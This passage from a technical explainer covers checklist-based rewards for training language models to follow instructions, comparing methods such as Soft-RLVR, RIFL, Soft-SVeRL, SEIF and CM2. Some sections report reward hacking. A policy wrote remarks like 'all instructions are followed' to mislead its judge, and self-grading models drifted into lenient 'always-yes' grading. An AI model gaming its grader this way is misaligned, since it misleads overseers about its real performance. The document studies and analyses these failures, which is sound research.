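The benchmarks don't systematically test factual accuracy either. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a model had to meet several conditions, including naming three domestic animals that can swim. It described rabbits as excellent swimmers with water-resistant fur. GPT-4 accepted rabbits because of this dubious claim and failed the response only because it also listed hamsters. When a constraint does depend on a fact, the score depends on whether the judge evaluates that fact correctly or simply accepts the response's claim.

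Long conversations are also untested. RLCF's training conversations had at most two turns, and FollowBench uses single requests. A model that satisfies five constraints in one reply could still exceed a word limit set ten turns earlier.

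## Soft-RLVR, a test of when checklists beat whole-response judgments

In RLCF's experiments, training with a judge that used a checklist produced a better model on all five benchmarks than training with the same judge without one. Dash and colleagues, at the Canadian AI company Cohere, repeated the comparison in May 2026 with online training and newer judges. The checklist was clearly better with a smaller judge, but its advantage on instruction following disappeared with a larger one.

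Soft-RLVR adapts reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as maths and code. Soft-RLVR uses a language-model judge instead of the program, and a pass rate instead of a single pass or fail.

### One grader for training and another for testing

The policy is Command R7B, a small Cohere model that had already had extra training on maths and code. The training data consists of 56,339 prompts from a collection published by Nvidia. Each prompt contains at least one constraint from IFEval's 25 types, so a program could check it exactly. Soft-RLVR doesn't use those programs, and works as follows:

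1. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 writes a checklist for each prompt. The checklist then stays fixed.
2. The policy writes eight responses to the prompt.
3. A judge answers each item once, with yes or no. The judge is GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B, two open reasoning models from OpenAI.
4. The reward for GRPO is the unweighted pass rate.

A policy can raise its pass rate with the judge by following instructions better or by writing responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Dash and colleagues therefore keep the exact rules for evaluation and measure progress on IFEval, where a wrongly accepted response still fails.

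This makes the gains unusually trustworthy but narrow. IFEval covers the same 25 types of constraint as the training prompts, so a higher score doesn't show that the policy became better at following other kinds of instruction. The programs also check only whether a response meets its constraints, not whether it is good in other ways.

### Results with the two judges

The table shows percentage scores after 500 training steps. Dash and colleagues included two maths benchmarks, MATH500 and AIME 2024, to check that training on instructions didn't damage other abilities.

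| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Checklists, GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Checklists, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| Exact rules | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |
| Imitating GPT-OSS-120B | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |

Training on the exact rules gained 15.0 points on IFEval. The checklists gained 10.3 and 11.1, or about 70% as much, although the judges make mistakes and never see the official list of constraints. Imitating the larger model's answers helped less on IFEval and made the policy worse at maths. (The maths gains from checklists are encouraging but small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 4 points is little more than one problem.)

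For the central comparison, the same judges gave a single yes or no to the whole response, and that verdict became the reward. These are the IFEval scores:

| Judge | Checklist | Whole-response judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 85.6 |

Checklists score 3.4 points higher than whole-response judgments with the smaller judge and 0.6 points lower with the larger one. On a benchmark of 541 prompts, those gaps are about 18 and 3 prompts. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates, reported the best run for each setting, and did not estimate how much repeated runs would vary, so the second gap is best treated as a tie. In maths, checklists still led with the larger judge, scoring 90.2% against 88.0% on MATH500.

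Moving to the larger judge added 4.8 points to whole-response training but only 0.8 to checklist training.

Checklists also require more judge calls, one per item instead of one per response. A developer who can run the larger judge would have done better with one call to it (85.6%) than with several calls to the smaller one (84.2%). Taking several whole-response votes per response would have made the comparison fairer, since repeated votes also reduce noise.

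### Averaging reduces noise, partial credit adds bias

Dash and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical analysis. Let S\* be 1 if a response really meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They treat S\* as the ideal reward and the pass rate as only a means of reaching strict success. Let Δ\* be the true pass rate minus S\*. It is 0 for a fully successful response. For a failing response, it is the share of items it meets, so the response about Paris that used the word "travel" has a Δ\* of 2/3.

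Four rates describe how often the judges are right. Dash and colleagues measured them by having both judges grade the untrained policy's responses, then comparing their verdicts with those of IFEval's programs. For the checklist rates, they used the true constraints as the checklist items.

| Symbol | Probability that the judge says | 20B | 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes to a whole response that meets every requirement | 0.477 | 0.552 |
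| q | no to a whole response that breaks a requirement | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| p′ | yes to an item that the response meets | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| q′ | no to an item that the response breaks | 0.717 | 0.712 |

Both judges do much better on single items than on whole responses when the response is correct. The larger judge is better than the smaller one only on whole responses, which fits the training results.

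The next step connects these rates to training. The reward for a response determines how far training moves the policy towards it or away from it:

update = (reward − b) · s

Here s is the direction in which the policy's parameters must change to make the response more likely (the gradient of its log-probability), and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The ideal update uses S\* instead of the reward. Subtracting the ideal update from the actual one cancels b and leaves (reward − S\*) · s. Since s is the same for both graders, the better grader for a given response is the one with the lower expected (reward − S\*)². This mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance.

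A failing response has S\* = 0. A whole-response judgment gives it a score of 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, so the mean squared error is 1 − q.

For a checklist with K items, a share Δ\* of the items truly pass, and each gets a yes with probability p′. The others each get a mistaken yes with probability 1 − q′. The expected reward is therefore

Δ\*·p′ + (1 − Δ\*)(1 − q′) = 1 − q′ + α′Δ\*

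where α′ = p′ + q′ − 1. The reward should be 0, so this whole amount is bias. The first part, 1 − q′, comes from the judge's mistakes. The second part, α′Δ\*, is partial credit, and a perfect judge would make it larger.

The variance is where the checklist gains. A yes/no verdict with probability μ of a yes has variance μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1/4. If the K verdicts are independent, the variance of their average is the sum of their variances divided by K²:

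variance ≤ K · (1/4) / K² = 1/(4K)

With three items, the variance is at most 1/12. A single verdict's can be as high as 1/4.

Theorem 1 combines the two parts. If the judge's verdicts on the items are independent for a given prompt and response, the checklist's mean squared error is no larger than that of the whole-response judgment whenever one of these conditions holds:

- The response meets every requirement (S\* = 1), and p′ ≥ p.
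- The response breaks a requirement (S\* = 0), and (1 − q′ + α′Δ\*)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q.

Both judges easily satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to meet, and it depends on how close the response came to success.

### The condition with measured numbers

Dash and colleagues don't work through an example, but their measured rates are enough for one. Suppose a checklist has three items and a failing response meets one of them. For the 20B judge, α′ is 0.590, and the calculation is:

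(1 − 0.717 + 0.590/3)² + 1/12 = 0.480² + 0.083 = 0.31

The limit is 1 − q = 0.34, so the checklist passes the test. It does not pass with the 120B judge, where the left side is also 0.31 but the limit is 0.29, because this judge is better at rejecting whole responses that fail. The next table repeats the calculation for every kind of failing response.

| Items met | 20B judge (limit 0.34) | 120B judge (limit 0.29) |
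|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.16, passes | 0.17, passes |
| 1 of 3 | 0.31, passes | 0.31, fails |
| 2 of 3 | 0.54, fails | 0.53, fails |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a checklist that fails the test may still have the lower error, as with the 120B judge's result for one item. The bound 1/(4K) assumes the largest possible variance, but the variance calculated from the measured rates gives an error of 0.288, just under the limit of 0.291.

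With two items met, the checklist is worse. The squared bias alone is about 0.46 for the 20B judge and 0.45 for the 120B judge, which already exceeds both limits. A longer checklist wouldn't help, because more items reduce only the variance. Whatever its length, the checklist has the higher error when a failing response meets more than about 51% of the items with the 20B judge, or 44% with the 120B judge. Near misses are well above these thresholds. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a user asks for two mystery books with their authors, and a response that leaves out the authors still scores 0.8.

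The assumption of independent errors also favours the checklist. If a judge misreads a response, it may get several items wrong at once, and averaging then removes less of the noise. Dash and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure how strongly the errors are correlated.

They do report that 81.5% of the responses meet a simpler condition on the bias alone. For a failing response, that condition is α′Δ\* ≤ q′ − q. Because q′ − q is only 0.055 for the smaller judge and 0.003 for the larger one, a failing response that satisfies even one item in ten doesn't meet the condition. The other 18.5% are presumably failing responses that earned partial credit. Their share is probably higher in the actual training. When a prompt's single IFEval constraint is the only item, a response can't earn partial credit, but DeepSeek-R1's checklist for the same prompt would usually have several items.

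### Where the analysis and the results disagree

The analysis correctly predicts that checklists help more with the noisier judge, but it doesn't explain why they only tied with whole-response judgments under the larger one. When a response meets all three requirements, the 120B judge's mean squared error is about 0.06 with a checklist and 0.45 without. Such responses were probably the majority, since the untrained policy already scored 73.9% on IFEval. Over all responses, the analysis would predict a large advantage for checklists with either judge.

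The mismatch may arise partly because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a judge scores every response to a prompt 0.2 too high, the subtraction removes the excess and the policy learns the same thing, but the theorem still counts the excess as error.

Another is that some of the verdicts counted as the whole-response judge's mistakes are reasonable. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science fiction books with their authors and a response that ends with "Happy Reading!" A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* satisfies the programs, but a judge might reject it because many people classify those books as political fiction. That rejection lowers p, although it may still be useful for training.

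The analysis also treats partial credit only as a distortion. In GRPO, partial credit can still provide a training signal when every response to a prompt fails, but an error measure that considers one response at a time can't capture this benefit.

### Better checklists or better judges

Dash and colleagues also varied the checklist source and the judge separately. They compared these runs after 200 steps instead of 500 to save compute. The table gives IFEval scores. "True constraints" means that the checklist items came directly from the dataset's record of each prompt's constraints.

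| Judge | Checklists by the untrained policy | Checklists by DeepSeek-R1 | True constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | n/a | 73.8 | n/a |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.6 |

Training on exact rules reached 87.2% at the same point. With the untrained policy as a fixed judge, the score didn't improve even with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, so breaking an instruction into simple questions doesn't help if the judge can't answer them.

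A good checklist matters more when the judge is weak. Replacing the policy's checklists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points with the 20B judge and 3.0 with the 120B judge. A stronger judge also helps more when the checklist is worse. Moving from the 20B to the 120B judge added 5.9 points with the policy's checklists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true constraints. The judge sees the full instruction next to each item, so a stronger one may be able to work out what a badly written item was meant to test.

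Most of the remaining loss comes from the checklists. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the 120B judge, the policy scores 3.2 points below one trained on exact rules. Replacing the checklists with the true constraints recovers 2.6 of those points, and the judge's errors account for the other 0.6. With the 20B judge, the checklists account for 3.5 points and the judge for 1.3.

The experiment exaggerates how much of the loss comes from the checklists, so it doesn't establish that developers should focus their effort on checklists. The true constraints are exactly what IFEval tests, while a generated checklist also includes items about content, such as whether every bullet point is about Paris. If only two of six items concern IFEval's constraints, a response can earn two-thirds of the reward without meeting either. The extra items lower the IFEval score relative to training on the true constraints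 alone, although a user would probably want the policy to satisfy those items too.

### Rewarding only strict success

In Dash and colleagues' central comparison, the whole-response judgment differs from the checklist in two ways. It uses one question instead of several, and it gives no partial credit. *AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports a comparison that keeps the checklist and changes only how credit is given.

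AdvancedIF is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with checklists, all written by human experts. Its three categories are single prompts with at least six instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and system prompts. The experts kept only prompts that had made a model fail. A model's score is its strict success rate, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini.

The training method, RIFL, uses Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in three roles. One copy learns from human examples to write checklists, a second learns from experts' item-by-item verdicts to grade responses, and the third is the policy. The standard reward is strict success, which He et al. compared with the pass rate and with an equal mix of the two.

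| Reward | Complex prompts | Earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Strict success | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Pass rate | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Strict success had the best average, 4.5 points above the pass rate. The other rows should be read with caution, because the three scores for the equal mix average 52.8, but the printed average is 55.7. Either that average or one of the scores is wrong. If the average is right and the error is in the first column, that score should be 64.3.

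The pass-rate row is also odd. It has the best result for earlier turns, but its result for complex prompts is almost 11 points below the original model's. Every other model in the paper does better on complex prompts than on earlier turns. The two numbers may have been swapped, in which case strict success would lead in all three categories. Correcting a swap wouldn't change the average, so it wouldn't affect the main finding.

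He and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that rewarding strict success trains the policy to meet every item rather than just most of them, and the benchmark also measures whether every item is met. This is plausible, but it means the comparison favours strict success. A benchmark that reported pass rates might have ranked the rewards differently.

The second is that the pass rate adds noise because the judge makes mistakes on individual items. This is hard to reconcile with Dash and colleagues' analysis, in which averaging the items reduces noise. Strict success depends on the same verdicts, and a single mistaken "no" changes its reward from 1 to 0.

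The 20B judge's rates measured in Soft-RLVR allow a comparison of the options. Under strict checklist success, a response gets a reward of 1 only if the judge marks every item as satisfied. If the verdicts are independent, a perfect response to a three-item instruction gets a 1 with probability 0.873³ = 0.67, and a response that breaks one item gets a 1 with probability 0.873² · 0.283 = 0.22. The table gives each reward's mean squared error, again relative to true strict success and with the variance calculated exactly.

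| Items met | Whole-response judgment | Checklist, pass rate | Checklist, strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Strict success on a checklist has a lower error than the whole-response judgment in every row. It also avoids the pass rate's large error on near misses, but it rejects a third of the perfect responses. By this measure, much of a checklist's benefit comes from asking separate questions and doesn't require partial credit.

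The advantage shrinks as checklists get longer. With seven items, the same judge would accept a perfect response only 39% of the time, less often than without a checklist. AdvancedIF's checklists average between six and ten items, so requiring a response to pass every item calls for an accurate judge. Training the judge was therefore an important part of RIFL. The conference version, *AdvancedIF* (2026), reports that this training barely changed accuracy on single items (84.6% to 84.8%) but raised the F1 score for detecting violations from 0.51 to 0.59.

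The policy's starting ability also matters. Maverick achieved strict success on 51.4% of AdvancedIF before training, so a group of its responses would often include both successes and failures. A weaker policy might fail on every attempt and get no signal from strict success. Neither paper compares the two rewards on policies of different strength, and the RIFL results come from single runs of one model.

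### Flattering the judge

Strict success didn't prevent reward hacking. In He and colleagues' early experiments, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into accepting them. One prompt asked for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation points. With an untrained judge, the policy wrote the invitation, added a tally of the exclamation points, and then produced one corrected version after another.

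He and colleagues added two items to every checklist, much as RLCF's developers had added their universal requirement. The first requires a clean response, without long self-evaluation, and the second requires a complete one. They report that this solved the problem, based on a comparison of sample responses. The benchmark results offer some support, since o3-mini graded them and had no part in training. RIFL also raised Maverick's score on MultiChallenge, a separate benchmark of long conversations, from 37.4 to 40.3. Its IFEval score hardly changed, from 89.9 to 90.0, because Maverick had little room to improve.

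### Between the pass rate and strict success

Partial credit can treat some items as more important than others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides items into essential and additional ones and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the scores, but it drops to 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items score at least 0.5 but less than 1. It also drops to 0 for faults such as endless repetition. For the Paris instruction, the bullet count, the topic and the banned word could be essential, and a lively style additional. A lively response that uses the word "travel" would get a reward of 0. Two responses that meet all three requirements could get different rewards for style.

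This prevents additional items from making up for a broken requirement, which is the bias that Dash and colleagues analyze. But like strict success, it gives no signal if every response from the policy breaks an essential item.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) identifies a different problem with the pass rate, which it calls ambiguity. If a prompt asks for four bullet points and the word "travel", a response with three bullet points that includes the word has the same pass rate as one with four bullet points that omits it. GRPO reinforces or discourages both responses equally, and it applies the same adjustment to every word of a response, including words unrelated to the failure.

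The proposed solution is a second model that estimates how relevant each token (a word or part of a word) is to each item. A token's score for an item is its relevance if the response passes the item, and minus its relevance if the response fails. The method then standardises these scores within the response, averages them over the items, and adds the result to the usual GRPO signal:

signal for a token = response-level signal + 0.5 · token-level signal

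The response-level signal can come from either the pass rate or strict success. If the Métro response fails only because of "travel", most of the extra penalty falls on that word and little on the three good bullet points. The paper reports that its method is more accurate than the baselines, both on whole instructions and on single items.

The method should help most when a failure has a clear location. If a requirement concerns the whole response, such as its tone, every token is about equally relevant, and standardising the scores removes nearly all of the token-level signal. A wrong bullet count is hard to locate, because any of the four bullet points could be the extra one.

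## Training a model on checklists it grades itself

Soft-RLVR relies on a separate judge. Dash and colleagues also tested a variant, Soft-SVeRL, in which the same model writes the responses and answers the checklist items about them. Developers can therefore train without running a second model, even when no stronger judge is available. The checklists still come from DeepSeek-R1.

### Two ways for the reward to rise

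When the policy also acts as the judge, its reward can rise because its responses improve or because it marks checklist items as met more readily. A fixed judge's scoring doesn't change during training, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge already scores highly.

Suppose the policy responds to the Paris instruction with four bullet points, all about Paris, and uses the word "travel". An accurate judge gives it 1/3. The reward rises to 2/3 if the policy learns to write three bullet points, but also if the model, when judging, starts answering yes to the question about three bullet points regardless of how many there are. In the extreme case, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse", the judge accepts almost every item for every response.

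The first of the two causes they name is that the policy and the judge have the same blind spots. A model that miscounts bullet points while writing will probably miscount them while grading. A good score on a fixed test of judging doesn't rule this out, because the judge has to grade whatever the policy currently writes.

The second cause is that training updates the same parameters for writing and grading responses. Making the model a more lenient judge raises the measured reward just as improving its responses does, and the ordinary objective does not distinguish between the two.

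In a run without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward improved. Updating the judge along with the policy seems to have caused the fall, and a weak judge alone probably doesn't explain it. The score barely moved in the Soft-RLVR run that used a frozen copy of the untrained policy as its judge, although that run was only half as long.

A complete collapse wouldn't explain the fall either. If every response got full marks, GRPO would have no score differences to learn from, and the score would stop changing. The policy presumably got worse earlier, when the judge overscored some bad responses more than others and training reinforced the ones it overscored most.

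### Four safeguards

Soft-SVeRL first takes several votes on each item, because a single verdict is noisy. An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes. If the judge has an 80% chance of voting yes each time, the item passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% with eight. If the chance is 30%, it passes about 3% of the time with three votes and 1% with eight. More votes separate good items from bad ones more reliably, but they don't help if the judge is consistently wrong.

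The second safeguard is training on labelled examples. Each example contains a prompt, a response, a checklist item and the correct answer to that item. The model answers the item and gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct. This gives it a standard for grading that doesn't depend on its own judgments.

The third is replay, which adds the policy's recent responses to this judging practice. These have no correct labels, so the model's own votes provide them, but only when the votes are fairly one-sided:

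| Replay label | Yes votes out of three | Yes votes out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 6 to 8 |
| None, item not used | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| No | 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 |

A yes label needs more agreement than a no label because wrongly accepting an item is a greater danger than wrongly rejecting one. Replay trains the judge on the kinds of responses it currently has to grade. It can also turn the judge's confident mistakes into training labels, so the labelled examples are needed to keep the judge accurate.

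When a response doesn't pass the whole checklist, the fourth safeguard penalizes yes votes on every item that received at least one. Suppose the Métro response gets three yes votes out of three for the bullet count, three for the topic and one for avoiding "travel". The penalty makes the mistaken vote on "travel" less likely in future. But it also discourages the six correct yes votes on the other two items, which replay encourages by labeling those items yes. A large penalty could therefore make the judge too strict.

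Dash and colleagues motivate the penalty with a formula for the best policy under a given reward, when training also limits how far the policy can move from its starting point:

P\*(y) = P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/T) / Z

P₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing response y, R(y) is its checklist reward, T sets how far the policy can move, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the judge becomes more lenient and adds 0.2 to every reward, the numerator and Z both grow by a factor of exp(0.2/T). These factors cancel, so the probability of each response stays the same.

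The same cancellation appears in the gradient with respect to the judge's parameters. One term raises the yes rate on good responses, and a second lowers it on the responses the policy typically writes. The penalty approximates the second term, but only on failed responses, to avoid suppressing real successes. This is more a rationale than a proof, since the actual runs don't limit how far the policy moves from the starting policy.

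The full objective combines the three training signals:

objective = response reward + λᵥ · judging accuracy − λₚ · yes rate on failed responses

The weights λᵥ and λₚ set the strength of the judging practice and the penalty.

### What the safeguards achieved

Dash and colleagues trained four versions for 100 steps each. Each row of the table makes one change to the row above.

| Version | IFEval |
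|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, λₚ = 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Smaller penalty, λₚ = 0.1 | 75.6 |
| Replay added | 76.3 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0 |

The total gain is 3.1 points, or about 17 of IFEval's 541 prompts. Each change adds only four or five prompts, which could easily be noise, so the ranking of the four versions is less convincing than the overall improvement. Soft-RLVR gained 8.5 points with the 20B judge, though over 200 steps.

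All four versions use labelled examples and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether either alone would prevent collapse. Practice on labelled examples might also improve the policy's writing directly, by teaching it what each constraint means. A run with that practice but no self-graded reward would show how much of the gain comes from self-grading.

The more serious limitation is that these runs lasted only 100 steps, while the unprotected run lasted 400. A judge that drifts slowly could still look sound after 100 steps, and Dash and colleagues call for longer tests.

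Taking eight votes on each item also reduces the savings from not running a second model. With eight responses and six checklist items, the model must produce 384 verdicts per prompt, compared with 48 when an external judge answers each item once.

Repeated runs would help too, because reward inflation doesn't always appear. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports five runs in which the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was both policy and judge on school maths problems. It judged each response as a whole, without seeing the correct answer. In three runs, the share of responses it accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy. In these runs, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterwards. The other two runs showed no inflation. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe.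 Inflation can also happen without the drop in accuracy that revealed it in Soft-SVeRL.

### Labels from the instruction's own constraints

A developer can also avoid an external judge by training a separate reward model on the policy's own responses. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) does this without human labels or a stronger model's judgments. Its reward model scores one constraint at a time, unlike the reward models that RLCF was compared with.

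The labels come from adding constraints one by one:

1. GPT-4o adds constraints, usually five, to each of 3,000 instructions.
2. The researchers split each instruction into versions with the first constraint, the first two, and so on.
3. A model responds to every version.
4. For each new constraint, the response written with it gets the label "satisfied", and the response written just before it was added gets "not satisfied".

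For example, a model might be asked to describe Paris in three paragraphs, then to do so again in a humorous tone. The second description becomes a positive example of humour and the first a negative one, and nobody checks whether either is funny. Some labels will be wrong, because a model can fail to be funny when asked, and responses often meet constraints such as a respectful tone without being asked to.

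Ren and colleagues report little harm from these errors. Three students ranked the five responses to each of 50 instructions by how well each met the constraints. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 with the order in which the constraints had been added, though this doesn't test individual labels. In a more direct check, the reward model reached 85.3% accuracy on held-out examples, compared with 86.1% for a version trained on manual labels.

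The reward model, a fine-tuned copy of a small Qwen or Llama model, gives the probability that a response satisfies a constraint. Programs check the constraints that have exact rules, which are about 40% of them. The reward for GRPO is the average of these scores. For example, if the reward model gives 0.9 for humour and 0.6 for suitability for children, and a program confirms the paragraph count with a score of 1, the reward is (0.9 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

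Training improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.9% to 78.9% on IFEval, from 47% to 52% on CFBench and from 55.1% to 57.5% on FollowBench. (Soft-SVeRL's IFEval starting point is the same by coincidence.) Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.8% to 83.0% on IFEval. Self-Rewarding, a method in which the model scores its own whole responses out of five, raised the Qwen model's IFEval score only to 75.2%.

The method relies on more outside help than the title suggests. It uses constraints from GPT-4o, and almost a third of its 20,000 training prompts are maths and science problems with known answers. The full method raised a Qwen reasoning model's IFEval score by 10 points, but the gain was 4.2 points smaller without the programs.

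Ren and colleagues also trained that reasoning model with QwQ-32B as an external judge:

| Source of the reward | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Their reward model and programs | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole response | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |

They say their reward model is as effective as QwQ-32B, but it trails by 4 points on CFBench when QwQ-32B grades each constraint. It is over 100 times faster, which may make up for the gap. The last two rows also show better results from asking the same judge separate questions than from asking it for one strict verdict.

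### Whether a separate reward model avoids the collapse

The reward model has its own parameters, which stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can't raise its reward by making the reward model more lenient. This removes the second cause of always-yes collapse.

The first cause remains possible because the reward model often starts from the same model as the policy and is trained on model-written responses. A policy can also exploit a fixed grader's mistakes, as Llama 4 Maverick did in RIFL's early experiments.

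The average reward rose from about 0.55 to 0.70 by step 200 and then levelled off, well short of the maximum. IFEval scores, which don't depend on the reward model, also rose, so training doesn't appear to have collapsed. But IFEval is scored by programs, which can't check tone or style, where a policy could exploit the reward model most easily. It is also unclear how long Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained, because its reward curve extends to step 200 while the paper's appendix gives 52 steps.

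### Grading with a frozen copy

*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same group, returns to self-grading but updates the judge less often. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy, replaced with the latest version in each round. The policy's reward is the share of constraints the judge marks as satisfied. A second model, trained alongside the policy, writes new instructions and earns a higher reward when the policy fails more of their constraints. Another frozen copy filters out contradictory instructions, which would otherwise be an easy way to make the policy fail.

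Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 76.5%, then 77.3%, then 78.6%. Without the progressively harder instructions, it reached 75.9%. Four other models also improved, by 2.2 to 5.1 points.

The judge can become more lenient only between rounds, when a new judge inherits whatever changed in the policy. The steady IFEval gains are evidence against a serious collapse over three rounds, but they don't directly measure the judge's accuracy.

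SEIF shows that a model can improve by grading itself without the labelled judging examples that Soft-SVeRL needs. It also suggests that Soft-RLVR's flat result with a frozen judge is less general than it seemed, though the two experiments used different models and instructions. The gains may still depend on how well the model judges at the start. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose only from 43.6% to 47.5% on IFEval with SEIF, while the group's earlier method, which used programs to check exact constraints, raised it to 65.2%.

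The evidence so far supports self-grading for modest gains in short runs, or with a judge that stays fixed within each round. It doesn't show that a model can keep improving when every training step also changes its judge. Running the protected version of Soft-SVeRL for at least 400 steps, with and without labelled examples, would test this.

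## CM2, checklist rewards for agents that use tools

The methods so far grade a single finished response. An agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a calendar, may take many steps before it replies, and the user may then ask for something else. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, used checklists to train agents for conversations like these. (They are a different team from RubricBench's.)

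Suppose a user writes, "Put the cheapest train from Lyon to Paris on Friday morning in my calendar, and tell me the price." The reply "Done, it costs €39" looks fine even if the agent never opened the calendar, so the judge also has to read the tool calls. The agent can't meet the calendar requirement in one step, because it has to find the trains first. If the user then asks the agent to text the arrival time to a friend, that adds new requirements. CM2 therefore has a separate checklist for each turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's reply.

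### Checklists from recorded dialogues

GPT-5 writes the checklists after reading a complete recorded dialogue, including the tool calls and their results. This costs about $0.10 per dialogue. Each item has a yes/no question and several other fields:

- a pointer to the evidence in the recording
- the part of the run to check, such as the tool calls or the final reply
- a pass condition and examples of failure
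- any items that must pass first
- a weight, with the weights in each turn adding up to 1
- a flag for items that the agent must pass before the conversation can continue

The flag is necessary because the user's messages come from the recording and don't adapt to the agent. A request to text the arrival time makes no sense if the agent never found a train. If the agent fails a flagged item, the run ends after that turn.

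### One request through the scoring

GPT-5 might write these items for the train request:

| Item | Weight | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the train search return Friday-morning trains from Lyon to Paris? | 0.3 | none |
| 2. Did the agent add the cheapest of them to the calendar? | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3. Does the reply give the price? | 0.3 | 1 |

After every step, the judge marks each item as passed or not yet passed. The agent earns an item's weight at the step where the item first passes, but only if the items it depends on had already passed. An agent that makes up a price without searching therefore gets nothing for item 3.

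Suppose the agent searches for Saturday by mistake, searches again for Friday, adds the right train to the calendar, and replies without the price. It earns 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for that turn. If it then handles the text message perfectly, its reward for the whole run is the average over the two turns, (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85.

This average could favor runs that end early. The printed formula divides by the number of turns in the run. Unless turns that the agent never reaches count as 0, a run that ends after scoring 0.7 in the first turn beats one that scores 1 in the first turn and 0.3 in the second, which averages 0.65.

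GRPO compares the run with others that start from the same request. Zhang and colleagues tried making this comparison for the whole run, for each turn, and for each step. Suppose the group averages 0.75 in the first turn and 0.45 in the second, or 0.60 overall, and that 90%, 75% and 60% of the runs pass items 1, 2 and 3. The table shows how strongly training would encourage (+) or discourage (−) each step in the first turn.

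| Step | Whole run | Each turn | Each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Saturday | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Search for Friday | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Add the train to the calendar | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Reply without the price | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.60 |

The step-level calculation covers the items that the agent could pass next, meaning those that haven't passed yet but whose prerequisites have. Each counts as 1 if the agent passes it at this step or later and 0 if it never does, minus the share of the group that passed it. The result is their weighted average. When the agent adds the train to the calendar, items 2 and 3 are both open:

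[0.4 · (1 − 0.75) + 0.3 · (0 − 0.60)]/0.7 = −0.11

Training would thus discourage a correct calendar entry because the agent later forgot the price, and encourage the Saturday search because the right search followed it. Giving credit to earlier steps helps when an item takes several steps to complete, but it rewards mistakes along with necessary steps.

### Why the verdicts are binary

RLCF's judge scores each item from 0 to 100, while CM2's judge answers only yes or no. Zhang and colleagues prefer yes-or-no answers because standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge scores four equally good runs 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 out of 10. After the division, the runs get −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same values as four runs scored 2, 5, 5 and 8. The policy then learns as much from random variation in the judge's scores as from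 a real difference. With yes-or-no items, equally good runs are more likely to get identical rewards, which leave no differences for the division to amplify.

This is a good argument, but the paper's experiments don't test it, because they don't include a run with open-ended scores. The final version of CM2 also omits the division by the standard deviation, which removes much of the problem for either kind of score. A drawback of binary verdicts is that one wrong answer about the calendar changes the turn's reward by 0.4. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a later system for training agents, also converts its rubric-based rewards to 0 or 1.

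### How finely to assign the reward

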